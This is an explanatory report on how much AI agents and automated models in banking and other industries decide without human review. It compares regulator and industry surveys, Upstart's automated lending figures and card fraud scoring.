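# How far AI agents make business decisions without human review in banking and other large industries

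## What counts as a decision taken without human review

An AI agent is software that chooses its own steps towards a goal and acts through tools such as databases, email or payment systems. It is built on a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text of its own. Developers released far more agents in 2025 than before and gave them more freedom to act alone, according to a research agenda by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) with more than 100 contributors. *The Mills Review* (July 2026), from Britain's financial conduct regulator, the FCA, describes the same shift in finance, where firms are moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them. How far this has gone depends on which refunds, loans, claims or orders take effect before anyone at the company has looked at them.

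Published estimates differ widely. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the FCA, only 2% of the firms that answered the detailed questions had agents with broad autonomy, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Five weeks later, the accounting and consulting group EY (2026) reported that 41% of the organisations in its own survey let agents "make or approve material business decisions". Both figures can be right because they describe different populations and permissions. Neither measures how often a decision takes effect before a person has seen it.

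### Agents and older decision software

Software made lending decisions long before language models existed. An automated decision model is a statistical model or rule set, such as a credit score with a cut-off, that returns one decision per case and does not plan steps. For example, a customer might apply to a bank for a loan of 8,000 dollars. The model turns the income, debts and repayment history on her form into a score of 655, which is above the cut-off of 620, so it returns an approval. Other software or an employee then writes the letter and moves the money.

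An agent would start from an instruction to process the application under the bank's lending policy. It reads the form, emails the customer to ask for a missing payslip and queries a credit bureau. It then compares the payslip with the salary payments in her account and finds a gap of $300 a month. It might ask her to explain, use the lower figure or pass the file to an employee. Then it decides, writes to the customer and, if the bank has given it access, books the loan. Nobody set these steps in advance, and they may differ for the next applicant.

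Bengio and colleagues distinguish agents from earlier generative AI by this ability to act on connected systems. Goss, Ilyasov and colleagues, writing about banks for the consultancy Deloitte, list three attributes: an agent works out its own approach to a goal, it connects to tools, data and other agents, and it operates with little or no supervision. The third is better left out of the definition, because an agent that must wait for approval before every action is still an agent, and whether a given agent waits is what needs to be established.

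Conventional credit-scoring models often operate with less human review than AI agents. A scoring model with a cut-off can refuse thousands of applicants a day without an employee opening a file, while an elaborate agent may only prepare files for an underwriter. If the agent calls the scoring model as one of its tools, the bank can truthfully say that an AI agent handles its loan applications, although approval still depends on a conventional score. Unlike a scoring model, an agent makes many small decisions before the final one, such as accepting a payslip or ignoring a discrepancy, and a reviewer who reads only the final recommendation will miss them. Goss and colleagues give the example of a loan agent that declines applicants without a clear rationale, which may put the bank in breach of fair-lending law.

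### When a person sees the case

A decision is taken without human review if it takes effect before any person has reviewed that particular case, even if people later check a sample. If an underwriter reads an applicant's file before the bank sends the refusal letter, a person has reviewed the decision. But if the bank sends a thousand refusal letters in a week as soon as they are generated, and an audit team reads fifty of the files on Friday, all thousand refusals were made without human review. This includes the fifty the team read, because those refusals had already taken effect. The audit can still catch a fault in the system and lead the bank to reopen cases. In the loosest arrangement, nobody reviews a case until a customer complains. This can miss errors because customers often cannot recognise them, and applicants whom the bank wrongly approves have little reason to complain.

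Some arrangements look like human review but fall short of it. A manager who writes a lending policy has considered a class of cases but none of the individual applications that the policy will later decide. A bank that holds each payment for an hour so that staff can stop it has created a chance for review, but any payment that nobody opens still goes out unreviewed. An employee who approves 400 recommendations an hour, at nine seconds each, is harder to classify. Goss and colleagues warn of such rubber-stamping in high-volume work. Company records will usually show that a person reviewed each of these recommendations, so the count of reviewed decisions is best treated as an upper limit on the number that someone actually considered.

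A firm can be fully responsible in law for a decision that none of its employees saw. On 30 October 2026 four British regulators, including the FCA and the competition authority, issued a joint statement on personal agents, which shop or deal with businesses on a user's behalf. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), the regulators said that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the deploying organisation's duty to comply with the law. The FCA also expects regulated firms to show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*.

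### Loops and levels

Companies often describe their safeguards as having a human "in the loop" or "on the loop". With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before it takes effect, so every refund waits until an employee releases it. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person monitors it and can intervene, so refunds go out while an employee watches a dashboard and can halt the agent. A refund under the second arrangement is a decision made without human review unless the employee opens the case before the money leaves.

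Opinion in finance has been moving towards the second arrangement. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told a central banking conference in June that relying on a human in the loop for all agent actions was "unlikely to be realistic", according to CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*. Banks and insurers had raised the same doubt with the Bank some months earlier, and its *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that several participants wanted risk management to put more weight on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. Goss and colleagues add that having a person at every step could cancel the efficiency the agent was supposed to bring. Accepting these arguments means treating unsupervised decisions as normal, with people focusing instead on the system's design beforehand and its record afterwards.

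The British survey sorts agents more finely, into four levels of autonomy. The refunds in the table are invented.

| Level | What the agent may do | Example | Can money leave before a person sees the case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Recommend; a person decides and acts | The agent suggests refunding 30 dollars, and an employee agrees and pays it | No |
| Constrained execution | Carry out actions within rules fixed in advance | The agent pays any refund under 50 dollars for a parcel that the carrier lists as lost | Yes, within the rule |
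| Conditional autonomy | Act, with a person's approval for certain actions | The agent settles complaints as it sees fit but asks a supervisor before refunding more than 200 dollars | Yes, below the threshold |
| Broad autonomy | Start and complete actions with little human involvement at the time | The agent notices a run of late deliveries, chooses which customers to compensate and pays them | Yes |

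Human control drops most sharply directly after decision support. At that level, people still make the decision and carry it out, as Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) explains. Biometric Update's *Banks prepare for AI agents, but consumers hesitate to hand over control* (2026) describes a report in which the identity-checking company Signicat draws the same line for consumers. Under "assistance", the software may compare products and fill in the form, but the person decides and presses submit. Under "agency", the AI makes the decision and carries it out in the person's name.

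Constrained execution already counts as deciding without human review. For example, a customer reports that a 38-dollar parcel never came, and the agent checks the carrier's record, finds that the case fits the rule and pays the refund. The agent's autonomy is narrow, since it cannot refund more than 50 dollars, offer a voucher or change the rule. Yet no employee learns of the refund until the monthly totals arrive, if at all. At 3,000 such refunds a week, averaging 25 dollars, the company pays out 75,000 dollars a week on cases that nobody has reviewed. A broadly autonomous agent that acted a dozen times a year would make far fewer unreviewed decisions.

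The levels describe how much freedom an agent has, not how much review its work receives. An agent with conditional autonomy and an approval threshold of 5 dollars is reviewed more closely than the constrained agent with its 50-dollar rule. Low shares for broad autonomy are therefore weak evidence that people review most decisions before they are taken. Firms also find it easiest to let agents act on their own in narrow tasks. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* quotes a global survey of the sector on products with enough built-in rules to be given "higher autonomy in well-defined, repeatable tasks".

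### Firms, systems and decisions

A percentage about AI autonomy can be a share of firms, of systems or of individual decisions, and headlines often omit which. For example, a hypothetical bank has 40 AI systems, of which two (5%) act before a person has seen the case and the other 38 only advise. In one year, the 40 systems contribute to a million decisions. The two unsupervised systems take 600,000 of these (60%), mostly small refunds and card blocks.

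In a survey of whether firms let any AI system act before review, this bank would count as a yes, and the share among banks exactly like it would be 100%. Only two of its 40 systems, or 5%, act this way, but they make 60% of its decisions. If those two systems had settled only 1,000 cases in the year, their share of decisions would fall to 0.1% and the other two percentages would not change. Only the count of decisions shows how often the bank acts without review, and it is the hardest of the three to obtain because it requires records of each case.

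Two matching figures from the British surveys have different bases. According to The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*, the 2024 edition classed 2% of AI use cases as capable of fully autonomous decision-making, and these included models that are not agents. The 2% reported in 2026 is a share of firms and covers only agents, so the two figures do not show a trend. The base can also change within a single summary. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) first reports that 75% of firms used AI, then that 17% of use cases ran on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. The choice of base also affects whose practice counts most. A share of firms gives a small lender the same weight as a global bank, while a share of systems gives more weight to firms with many systems. Lewis Silkin notes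 that ten respondents accounted for 43% of all the AI systems reported in 2026.

These counts don't measure how much is at stake in each decision. In the British survey, firms rate a system's materiality, meaning how much harm its failure could do to their customers or business. EY applies the word to decisions instead, and its examples of "material business decisions" are starting financial transactions and signing contracts. A system that pays small refunds could rank low on materiality and still take most of a company's unreviewed decisions.

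### How far to trust each kind of evidence

Evidence on this subject deserves more weight the better its author could see inside the company and the more the author stands to lose by being wrong. Regulators' findings deserve the most weight on both counts, because a supervisor can demand documents and question staff. According to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026), the FCA published observations in October 2026 from its testing with firms that year and listed "overstating capabilities" among the poor practices. A regulator's survey deserves much less weight because the firms supply the answers, as they did for the figures on autonomy published by the Bank of England and the FCA.

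Court and enforcement records come next. They contain sworn statements and internal documents that an opponent has had reason to challenge. How much they establish depends on the stage of the case, since a complaint contains allegations and many cases end in settlements that leave the facts unresolved. Company filings are the next most reliable, because a listed company risks legal action if it misleads investors. That risk helps limit AI washing, which means overstating to customers or investors what a company's AI does or understating the human work involved. But filings can be vague. A reference to "AI-driven operations" may be accurate without making clear whether anyone approves the output.

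Measured logs, the records that a system writes as it works, could in principle settle how many decisions are taken without human review. If a log records the time of each decision and each human review, anyone with the log can calculate the share that went unreviewed. Logs rank below filings only because the company usually owns them, selects the period and publishes a summary that outsiders cannot check. They belong near the top of the ranking when an independent examiner has examined the raw records.

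Survey results depend on what respondents know and are willing to admit. EY's respondents were senior leaders at organisations that already used agents, and EY describes the results as self-reported and unweighted. A chief executive may know that company policy lets an agent start payments but not know whether a clerk checks each one. EY also sells assurance and consulting, which gives it an interest in the finding that organisations with better controls over their agents report greater savings.

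The reliability of press accounts depends on their sources, and many accounts describe plans. In December 2025, NatWest, Lloyds and Starling said they were working with the FCA to prepare trials with retail customers, according to Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). This is good evidence of what the banks intended, but it doesn't show what any agent later did.

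Statements by vendors and their trade bodies rank last, because they advertise a product and are seldom penalised for overly favourable wording. *Agents of Change* (2026), from the British technology trade association techUK, describes its examples from finance as live production systems rather than pilots. That may well be accurate, but a live system can still require an employee to approve every output, so the description doesn't establish that these systems make decisions without human review.

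## What firms report in surveys about the autonomy of their agents

### The 2026 survey of British financial firms

The most detailed public figures on the autonomy of AI agents come from a survey of British financial firms. In July 2026 the Bank of England and the FCA invited regulated firms to describe their AI systems, and they published the results on 26 October. Participation was voluntary, according to the law-firm post *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (Berchem, 2026). Of the 196 firms that replied, including banks, insurers and investment firms, only 105 completed the full questionnaire, which contained the detailed questions about agents.

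Of those 105 firms, 80% used agents and another 14% planned to introduce them within a year, according to DIGIT. The table gives the percentage of firms with agents at each level of autonomy and the approximate number of firms this represents.

| Level of autonomy | Share of the 105 firms | Number of firms | Share of the 84 firms with agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support | 80% | 84 | about 100% |
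| Constrained execution | 46% | 48 | 57% |
| Conditional autonomy | 22% | 23 | 27% |
| Broad autonomy | 2% | 2 | 2% |

The percentages in the second column add up to 150% because one firm can run agents at several levels of autonomy. For example, a bank might have one agent that drafts credit memos for underwriters, another that resets employees' passwords under a fixed rule, and a third that settles small complaints but asks a supervisor about large ones. That bank would appear in the first three rows.

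The headline figure of 2% represents about two of the 105 firms that responded. If they were a random sample of the industry, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 0.2% to 6.7%. But firms chose whether to reply, which adds uncertainty that this interval does not include. Firms with ambitious AI programmes may have been keener to take part, while those with agents they would rather not discuss with a supervisor may have stayed away. Legal 500 cautions that the results describe the participants and not the whole sector. The effect on customers also depends on which two firms these are. Ten respondents accounted for 62% of all high-materiality systems, as Lewis Silkin notes, so broad autonomy at two of those ten could affect far more customers than at two small lenders.

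The 46% of firms with constrained execution are more relevant to how often decisions take effect without human review, because agents at that level act without case-by-case approval. Agents with conditional autonomy also do this for some of their actions. Between 48 and 73 firms have at least one agent beyond decision support. The number is 48 if every firm reporting conditional or broad autonomy also reports constrained execution, and 73 if no firm reports more than one of these three levels. So between 57% and 87% of the firms with agents have at least one that can act before a person has seen the case, although only two firms report broad autonomy.

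Much of what these agents do is probably internal work, since DIGIT reports that productivity and coding agents were the most common types. Only 16% of firms used agents for automated customer communications, or 34% including planned deployments. For executing trades, initiating payments or approving customer outcomes, the share was at most 9%, or about nine firms, even including plans for the coming year. Large trading firms such as JPMorgan and Citadel likewise say they do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article relaying Financial Times reporting. British firms appear willing to let agents act alone, but seldom to move money or decide a customer's case.

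### Controls before and after launch

When nobody reviews a case before an agent acts, the firm depends on checks before launch and monitoring afterwards. British firms report more checks before launch than monitoring. Some 94% had AI policies, principles or standards for the whole firm, and 84% had a central governance or model-risk forum, a committee that examines models across the business. Lewis Silkin reports that human approval, review before deployment and checks on vendors were also common. But only about half of firms reported ongoing monitoring, and DIGIT gives similar shares for periodic reviews and for leakage testing, which checks whether a system reveals confidential data.

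"Human approval" is ambiguous here. Lewis Silkin lists it among the stronger controls before deployment, so it may mean that a manager agreed to switch the system on. A high share of firms could therefore have human approval and still let agents make many decisions that no person sees in advance.

These percentages also can't show whether the firms that monitor their systems are the ones whose agents act alone. About 46% of firms have agents in constrained execution, and about half carry out ongoing monitoring. The two groups could be almost identical or have no firm in common.

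Firms report knowing less about the AI they buy than about the AI they build. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that outside suppliers provided 39% of all reported systems in 2026, up from 33% in 2024 and 17% in 2022. Among high-materiality systems, where a failure would do the most harm, the suppliers' share rose from 35% to 53% in two years. While 77% of firms reported deep technical knowledge of systems built in-house, only 24% did for bought-in systems, and 81% relied on vendors' assurances and contracts. Legal 500 ties the 81% figure specifically to high-materiality bought-in systems.

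This gap in knowledge makes the answers about autonomy less reliable. Suppose an insurer buys a claims assistant that only makes recommendations, and a later update lets it close duplicate claims by itself. The insurer's compliance team could keep reporting it as decision support until someone noticed. In Wraight's account, 54% of firms reported difficulty applying their model-risk rules to vendors' models, and 34% named limited transparency as a major constraint on buying AI from outside.

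Leaving a supplier may be hard as well. The three largest providers of model access accounted for 54% of the reported relationships with such providers, and Lewis Silkin notes that only a minority of firms had tested their plans for leaving a provider. An unwelcome change in one supplier's agent could therefore affect many firms that have not tested a way to replace it.

### Why the 2% of 2024 and the 2% of 2026 are not a trend

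In the previous edition of the survey, in 2024, the Bank of England and the FCA received 118 responses and reported that 55% of AI use cases had some degree of automated decision-making. They described 24% of those as semi-autonomous, meaning that the system could make a range of decisions alone but people were meant to oversee critical or ambiguous ones. Again, only 2% of use cases had fully autonomous decision-making.

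This is a share of use cases, so it doesn't measure how many firms had a fully autonomous system, which is the quantity closest to the 2026 figure. The large international banks had a median of 49 use cases each in 2024. If ten banks each had 49 use cases, including one fully autonomous use case, only 2% of use cases would be fully autonomous even though every bank had one.

The technology also differs. Foundation models made up 17% of use cases in 2024, while generative AI accounted for 56% of reported systems by 2026. The most common type of model in 2024, at 32%, was gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees into a single prediction. A fully autonomous use case in 2024 could therefore have been a model that automatically blocks suspicious card payments, which the 2026 questions about agents would not cover.

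The mix of systems also changed, which would distort a comparison of shares even if both surveys had counted the same thing. Firms rated 16% of use cases as highly material in 2024 and about 7% of systems in 2026, although Wraight notes that the absolute number rose. The total number of reported systems must therefore have more than doubled, with most of the growth in systems of lower materiality. If a bank adds 50 writing assistants, the share of its systems that decide alone falls, even if it makes loans exactly as before. The respondents changed too, and the regulators warned that this limits comparisons between the editions.

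The 2024 report is inconsistent about what its 55% figure measures. A chart label refers to a percentage of firms, but the summary and main text both give the figure as a share of use cases, so that is the safer reading.

Press coverage overstated the figure's significance. The Stack ran a headline saying that UK banks were deploying fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk. The article correctly gave the figure as one in 50 use cases, but added that "a further 55%" involved some automated decision-making. The report's 55% appears to include the fully autonomous use cases.

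The headline's reference to banks also goes beyond the evidence. Banks made up 68 of the 118 respondents, and the report's passage on automated decisions does not identify which firms had the fully autonomous use cases or how much was at stake in them. The Stack attributed the shift towards autonomy to generative AI, but the passage does not make that link. Some of the article's most specific warnings about systemic risk came from a speech that Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor, gave in October, before the survey appeared.

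### EY's survey of large organisations that use agents

EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) presents much higher figures for a very different group. EY designed the survey with the research company Oxford Economics and surveyed 1,754 senior leaders (1,606 company executives and 148 government officials) in 17 sectors and 25 countries. Their organisations all used agents already and had annual revenue or a budget of at least 250 million dollars, or a billion dollars in larger markets. The fieldwork ran from 17 July to 19 August 2026 and overlapped with the British survey, so growth in the use of agents between the two surveys cannot explain the difference in their results.

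In EY's sample, 41% of organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions. EY's examples include initiating financial transactions (21%) and signing and executing contracts (19%). But a person may still review what an agent has approved or initiated before it takes effect. For example, a purchasing agent may create a payment order that an accountant must release, or give the first of two approvals that an invoice needs. Some organisations in the 41% could therefore have a person review every material decision in time to stop it.

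The 41% figure also measures whether companies give agents permission, not how often the agents use it. A company whose agent signed one routine software renewal last year counts the same as one whose agents sign 300 contracts a day. EY's release gives no minimum amount for a "material" payment.

In EY's survey, 99% of organisations reported an issue or near miss with an agent in the past year. This includes wrong actions that the organisation blocked before they had any effect. EY did not measure severity, so it would count an organisation whose software rejected an invoice with the wrong date the same as one that paid a million dollars to the wrong supplier. Almost any large organisation that has used agents for months would probably meet so broad a definition, so the figure is poor evidence of how much harm agents do.

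In EY's survey, 6% of organisations said they could monitor most or all of their agents, detect their errors and recover from them. Among organisations where an agent had taken an incorrect action, 77% of this group stopped every such action before it took effect, compared with 62% of the others. At the remaining 38% of the others, at least one incorrect action took effect. This is some of the best survey evidence that agents' actions go through before anyone corrects them. The results don't show whether a person or other software stopped the rest, and EY notes that the difference between the groups is a correlation.

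In EY's survey, 62% of respondents said that capable human judgment covered most or all of their agents, but only 23% applied it consistently to every agent, and 35% did not report being able to halt an agent or revoke its access immediately. Live monitoring covered most or all agents at 52% of organisations, which is close to the British finding that about half of firms carry out ongoing monitoring. Bodies with different interests ran the two surveys and questioned different people, so their agreement deserves some weight. The monitoring figures also mean that nobody may be watching the agents in many organisations where managers describe their staff as "on the loop".

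### What other surveys count as use, autonomy and trust

Surveys of the financial industry differ on how many firms use agents. The British figure is 80%. A report published in June by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, found that 62% of financial services firms use them, according to CIO Dive. Hong Kong's securities regulator, the SFC, found that 30% of firms use them and another 25% are running pilots, according to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業* ("Agentic AI sweeps the financial industry").

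In July and August 2026, the SFC surveyed 20 major financial institutions and their 78 licensed affiliates in Hong Kong. Its main percentages are all multiples of five, consistent with a base of 20, so the 30% may represent only six groups. The SFC counted institutions that used agentic AI in their business operations, with differing degrees of autonomy and human involvement. The uses included retrieving data, drafting content, developing software and some activities related to trading. The 30% therefore covers use at any level of autonomy and is comparable to the British figure of 80%, not the 2%.

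A large difference remains between Britain and Hong Kong in the same summer. Firm size does not seem to be the main reason, because the large Hong Kong institutions reported fewer agents than the British sample, in which almost half of the firms had ten or fewer AI systems. Part of the difference may come from how "agent" is defined. The British survey counts agents that only recommend, while a Hong Kong bank may class the same product as an ordinary AI assistant. In Hong Kong, 90% of institutions had already connected AI tools to their internal systems, so many had software that was close to being an agent. Counting pilots also raises the Hong Kong figure to 55%.

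Global evidence shows a similar gap between trying agents and using them beyond pilots. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (CCAF), drew on a survey that also included financial authorities. The report describes an industry moving from older machine learning towards generative AI and "increasingly autonomous agentic AI systems", but people may still approve most decisions during that shift. The global survey that Burges Salmon summarises found that over half of financial firms were experimenting with agents but only about 21% had moved beyond the pilot stage. Burges Salmon expects this 21% to consist mainly of fintechs, young technology companies that offer financial services. If so, the share among established banks would be lower.

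Surveys differ even more in what they mean by "autonomy" than in what they mean by "use". The Cloud Security Alliance found that 93% of the financial firms with agents gave them autonomy. This figure is comparable to the British share of firms with any agent beyond decision support, rather than to the British 2%, because agents in constrained execution or with conditional autonomy also have some autonomy.

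On that basis, the two surveys nearly agree. Multiplying the Alliance's 62% by its 93% gives 58% of all firms in its survey. In the British survey, between 46% and 70% of the 105 firms had an agent that went beyond decision support, a range that includes the Alliance's 58%. The match could be a coincidence, because the Alliance's respondents may have used the word "autonomy" differently, but the two results need not conflict.

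Looser survey questions produce higher numbers. The software company SAS commissioned a survey of 2,700 decision-makers in 28 countries, and nearly 90% said agents played some decision-making role in their organisations, according to Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026). An agent that ranks job applicants for a manager plays some role in the decision, even if the manager reads every application, so the 90% includes organisations whose agents only support human decisions.

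The definition of an agent can inflate results in the same way. A survey reported by FF News defined an AI agent as a system that can perform specific tasks without human intervention, and gave a chatbot as the example. That definition covers a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours, even though it doesn't choose its own steps or decide anything about a customer's money. In that survey, 43% of respondents said that their organisation used agents for customer communications, including personalised financial advice. The British survey's figure for automated customer communications was 16%.

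Stated trust in agents is an even weaker guide to what firms let them do. In SAS's survey, 66% of respondents trusted agentic AI. In EY's, 54% of the well-equipped organisations and 33% of the others trusted agents to carry out financial transactions without prior human approval. Weighted by group size, that is about 34% overall, but only 21% of organisations let agents initiate such transactions. At least an eighth of the sample therefore trusted agents to carry out these transactions but did not let them initiate any.

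At the other extreme, Fortune (2025) reported that only 6% of companies fully trusted agents to run their core business processes autonomously. Harvard Business Review Analytic Services surveyed 603 business and technology leaders for this figure in July 2025, with sponsorship from the automation company Workato and Amazon Web Services. The British and EY surveys came about a year later, so some of the difference may reflect growing confidence. But the wording alone would produce a low figure, because a manager who lets an agent pay small invoices can still say she doesn't fully trust agents or won't let them run core processes.

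### Reconciling the figures

The widest gap between comparable surveys is between EY's 41% and the British 2%, but the two figures cover different permissions. EY's figure covers any material decision that an agent makes or approves, while the British figure covers only the highest of four levels of autonomy. A rule-bound agent that approves supplier invoices could count towards EY's figure, but the British survey would class it as constrained execution. The most comparable figures are for starting payments, where the gap is much smaller. EY reports 21% for initiating financial transactions, and the British figure for initiating payments is at most 9%, including plans for the next year.

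EY's figure excludes firms without agents. Excluding them from the British figure too narrows the remaining gap slightly, since nine firms are 9% of the 105 respondents but 11% of the 84 that already have agents. The share for broad autonomy stays at about 2%. The exclusion explains little of the gap because most of the British firms that answered these questions already have agents.

| Comparison | EY | British survey | Gap in percentage points |
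|---|---|---|---|
| Headline figures: material decisions and broad autonomy | 41% | 2% | 39 |
| Starting transactions or payments | 21% | 0% to 9% | 12 to 21 |
| The same, among organisations with agents | 21% | 0% to 11% | 10 to 21 |

The British figures in the last two rows are ranges because the published ceiling combines current use with plans. The remaining gap is 10 points if all nine firms already let agents start payments and 21 points if none does. Matching the questions and removing non-users therefore account for roughly half to three-quarters of the original 39-point gap.

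Differences between the respondents probably explain part of the rest. EY's "financial transactions" could include a manufacturer's order for spare parts or a retailer's payment to a haulier. A British bank asked about payments is likely to think of its customers' money, where a mistake brings in the regulator. EY's organisations are also large, while the British sample includes small firms with few systems of any kind. EY's release gives no separate results for banks or Britain, so it is impossible to measure how much sector, size and country each contribute.

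The respondents also differed in what they knew and in their reasons for caution. The senior leaders in EY's survey may know company policy better than daily practice. The British firms were reporting to their regulators, which gave them a reason to check their answers but also to describe their agents as tightly controlled. The regulators published the 2024 results only in anonymous and combined form, which reduces the incentive to emphasize control but doesn't remove it, because the regulators still receive the answers.

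The sponsors also gain from different answers. EY sells assurance and consulting, so it benefits from findings that delegation is common, problems are almost universal and few organisations have the full set of controls. SAS and the sponsors of the Harvard survey sell software to companies that want to automate more. The British regulators have less to gain from a high or a low figure. According to Legal 500, the FCA's chief executive told a parliamentary committee in October that the FCA was not asking for new powers over AI. These interests don't imply that anyone falsified results, but a sponsor can influence the headline figure by choosing to ask about "some" role in decisions or "full" trust.

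The regulators' survey is the better guide to British finance because it separates the levels of autonomy, includes firms without agents and covers specific actions. EY's survey is more useful for large organisations in other industries. It suggests that roughly one in five of those using agents lets them start financial transactions, but the answers don't show how many of those transactions a person sees before the money moves.

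## Loans and card payments decided by models alone

Lenders were making loans without human review on a large scale before AI agents existed. Software from the American company Upstart assesses loan applications for more than 100 banks and credit unions. In the second quarter of 2026, 91% of the loans made through it were "fully automated", according to Upstart's *Form 10-Q/A* (2026), a corrected quarterly report to the American securities regulator. That works out to about half a million loans in three months. Upstart describes models that estimate credit risk, verify income and identity, and detect fraud. These tasks fit automated decision models rather than agents.

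The practice predates ChatGPT, which appeared in 2022. In a customer story, the chipmaker NVIDIA (2020) reported that Upstart's software approved more than two-thirds of its loans instantly and automatically. NVIDIA was advertising its chips, but the figure is plausible given what Upstart later told its regulator.

### What "fully automated" covers

Upstart counts a personal loan as fully automated if nobody at the company had to act between the customer's first request for a rate and the release of the money. For car loans and home equity lines of credit, which let owners borrow against their houses, it considers only the steps up to approval, because local rules and outside parties may require a person to act before the money goes out. A home equity line can therefore count as fully automated even if a notary later has to witness the signature.

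The definition covers only Upstart's own involvement, so an employee of a partner bank could read a file without affecting the percentage. The rating agency KBRA names four partner banks in Upstart's programme. They apply their own underwriting standards but use Upstart's application process, credit model and verification. The 91% figure is therefore best read as an upper limit on the share of loans that no lender's employee saw.

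The percentage covers only loans that went ahead, so it leaves out refusals. Upstart also publishes a conversion rate, which is the number of loans divided by the number of genuine requests for a rate. It was 19.7% in the second quarter of 2026, which suggests that about 80% of those requests ended without a loan.

| | Second quarter of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Loans made | 372,599 | 558,014 |
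| Share fully automated | 92% | 91% |
| Fully automated loans | about 343,000 | about 508,000 |
| Loans that needed someone at Upstart | about 30,000 | about 50,000 |
| Requests for a rate | about 1.8 million | about 2.8 million |
| Requests that led to no loan | about 1.4 million | about 2.3 million |

The estimates for 2026 are somewhat too high because Upstart's loan count includes withdrawals from Cash Line, its new revolving credit line, while the automation and conversion rates exclude them.

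Many of the 2.3 million requests ended because the customer disliked the offer or never finished the form. The rest were refusals. Software probably handles refusals alone even more often than approvals, since a lender has no reason to check the payslip of someone whose credit record already rules her out. Upstart's partners may therefore refuse more people without human review than they accept that way, but the published figures don't show whether they do.

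In a year, the number of automated loans rose by about 165,000 and the number that needed an employee rose by about two-thirds, but the automated share fell by only one percentage point. The share may differ between products, and Upstart warns that the overall figure may fluctuate with the mix of loans it offers. The share was also 91% in the third quarter of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Upstart Says Originations Leap as Consumer Credit Strength Improves*.

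In 2025, Upstart's partners made 1.5 million loans worth 11 billion dollars, according to Upstart's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). In its results for the third quarter of 2026, Upstart (2026) reported a record 574,089 loans and described "more than 90%" of its loans as fully automated. These figures are better evidence than a survey answer because Upstart publishes its definition of "fully automated", but the company also sells automation and its quarterly accounts are unaudited.

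### How software decides a loan application

Suppose a nurse applies online for 6,000 dollars. The amounts and limits in this example are invented, and the process is simplified.

The software first checks her identity by comparing her name, address and date of birth with outside records. It then collects data about her finances, including a credit report, which requires her consent. Upstart (2020), in an application to the American consumer-finance regulator, the CFPB, listed this consent among the documents that online applicants typically receive. A model uses the report, her income and her debts to estimate an 8% chance that she will default within a year. The bank's cut-off is 12%, so she passes.

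The same estimate sets her price. Assume that she repays everything after one year, that the bank recovers a quarter of the money from borrowers who default, and that it wants an average return of 7%. The interest rate i must then satisfy

(1 − 0.08) × (1 + i) + 0.08 × 0.25 = 1.07

which gives a rate of about 14.1%. An applicant with a 12% chance of default would pay about 18.2%. Nobody at the bank chooses either rate for either customer.

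Lenders also adjust these models as the economy changes. Upstart (2026) publishes an index of how far economic conditions raise losses on its loans, and regularly recalibrates its underwriting model to a value close to it. Between 5 October and 3 November 2026, the index rose from 1.49 to 1.53. If a lender raised every applicant's estimated risk in the same proportion, someone with an 11.8% chance of default in October would have a 12.1% chance in November. A lender with a 12% cut-off would approve her in October and refuse her in November, although her finances had not changed. The staff who recalibrate the model therefore affect applicants near the cut-off without reviewing their individual applications.

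Some cases fall into a referral band, where the lender wants more information before it decides. The nurse might fall into this band if she reports an income of 4,800 dollars a month but her bank account shows 4,100. According to Upstart's *Checking your loan application status*, many applicants get an instant decision, while others must upload documents first. Upstart's *Documents needed to apply for a loan* lists inconsistent or missing information as reasons for such a request. The British lender Zopa may also ask for proof of identity, bank account or income, even after showing a guaranteed rate, and may then decline the application, according to its *Am I guaranteed to get the loan in my eligibility tab*.

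When a lender refers a case and requests documents, the case may still be decided without human review, because software can extract the salary from a payslip and compare it with the application.

If the nurse fails the cut-off or the bank can't verify her income, the software rejects her application. In the United States she then receives an adverse action notice, a letter giving the reasons. Upstart's *Why your loan application may not have been approved* lists past-due accounts, heavy use of existing credit and incomplete verification among the possible reasons, and refers applicants to the notice for more detail.

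### How software approves or blocks a card payment

Card payments leave even less room for human review. Suppose a customer taps her card to buy 74 dollars of petrol 300 miles from home. The terminal sends a request to the petrol station's bank, which forwards it through the card network to the bank that issued her card. That bank's software checks that the card is active, that its security code is valid and that she has enough money or credit. A fraud model scores the payment using details such as the amount, the place, the type of shop and the time since her last purchase. If the score is above a cut-off, the software declines the payment. Otherwise it approves it. The terminal shows the answer within a second or two.

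The scoring takes a small part of that time. Visa said in 2019 that it had used AI to analyse more than 127 billion transactions in the previous year, in about a millisecond each. In February 2024 Mastercard said a new version of its scoring system took less than 50 milliseconds. No employee can read a case that quickly, so these authorisations take effect without human review. For some online purchases the bank asks the customer to confirm the payment in an app, but its staff still do not review it.

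Fraud is rare, so even an accurate model blocks many honest customers. If 1,000 of a million payments are fraudulent, a model that blocks 70% of the fraudulent payments and only 0.3% of the genuine ones will stop 700 frauds and about 3,000 genuine purchases. Roughly four out of five blocks are then mistakes. The bank can raise the cut-off for blocking a payment so that it blocks fewer honest customers, but it will then let more fraud through.

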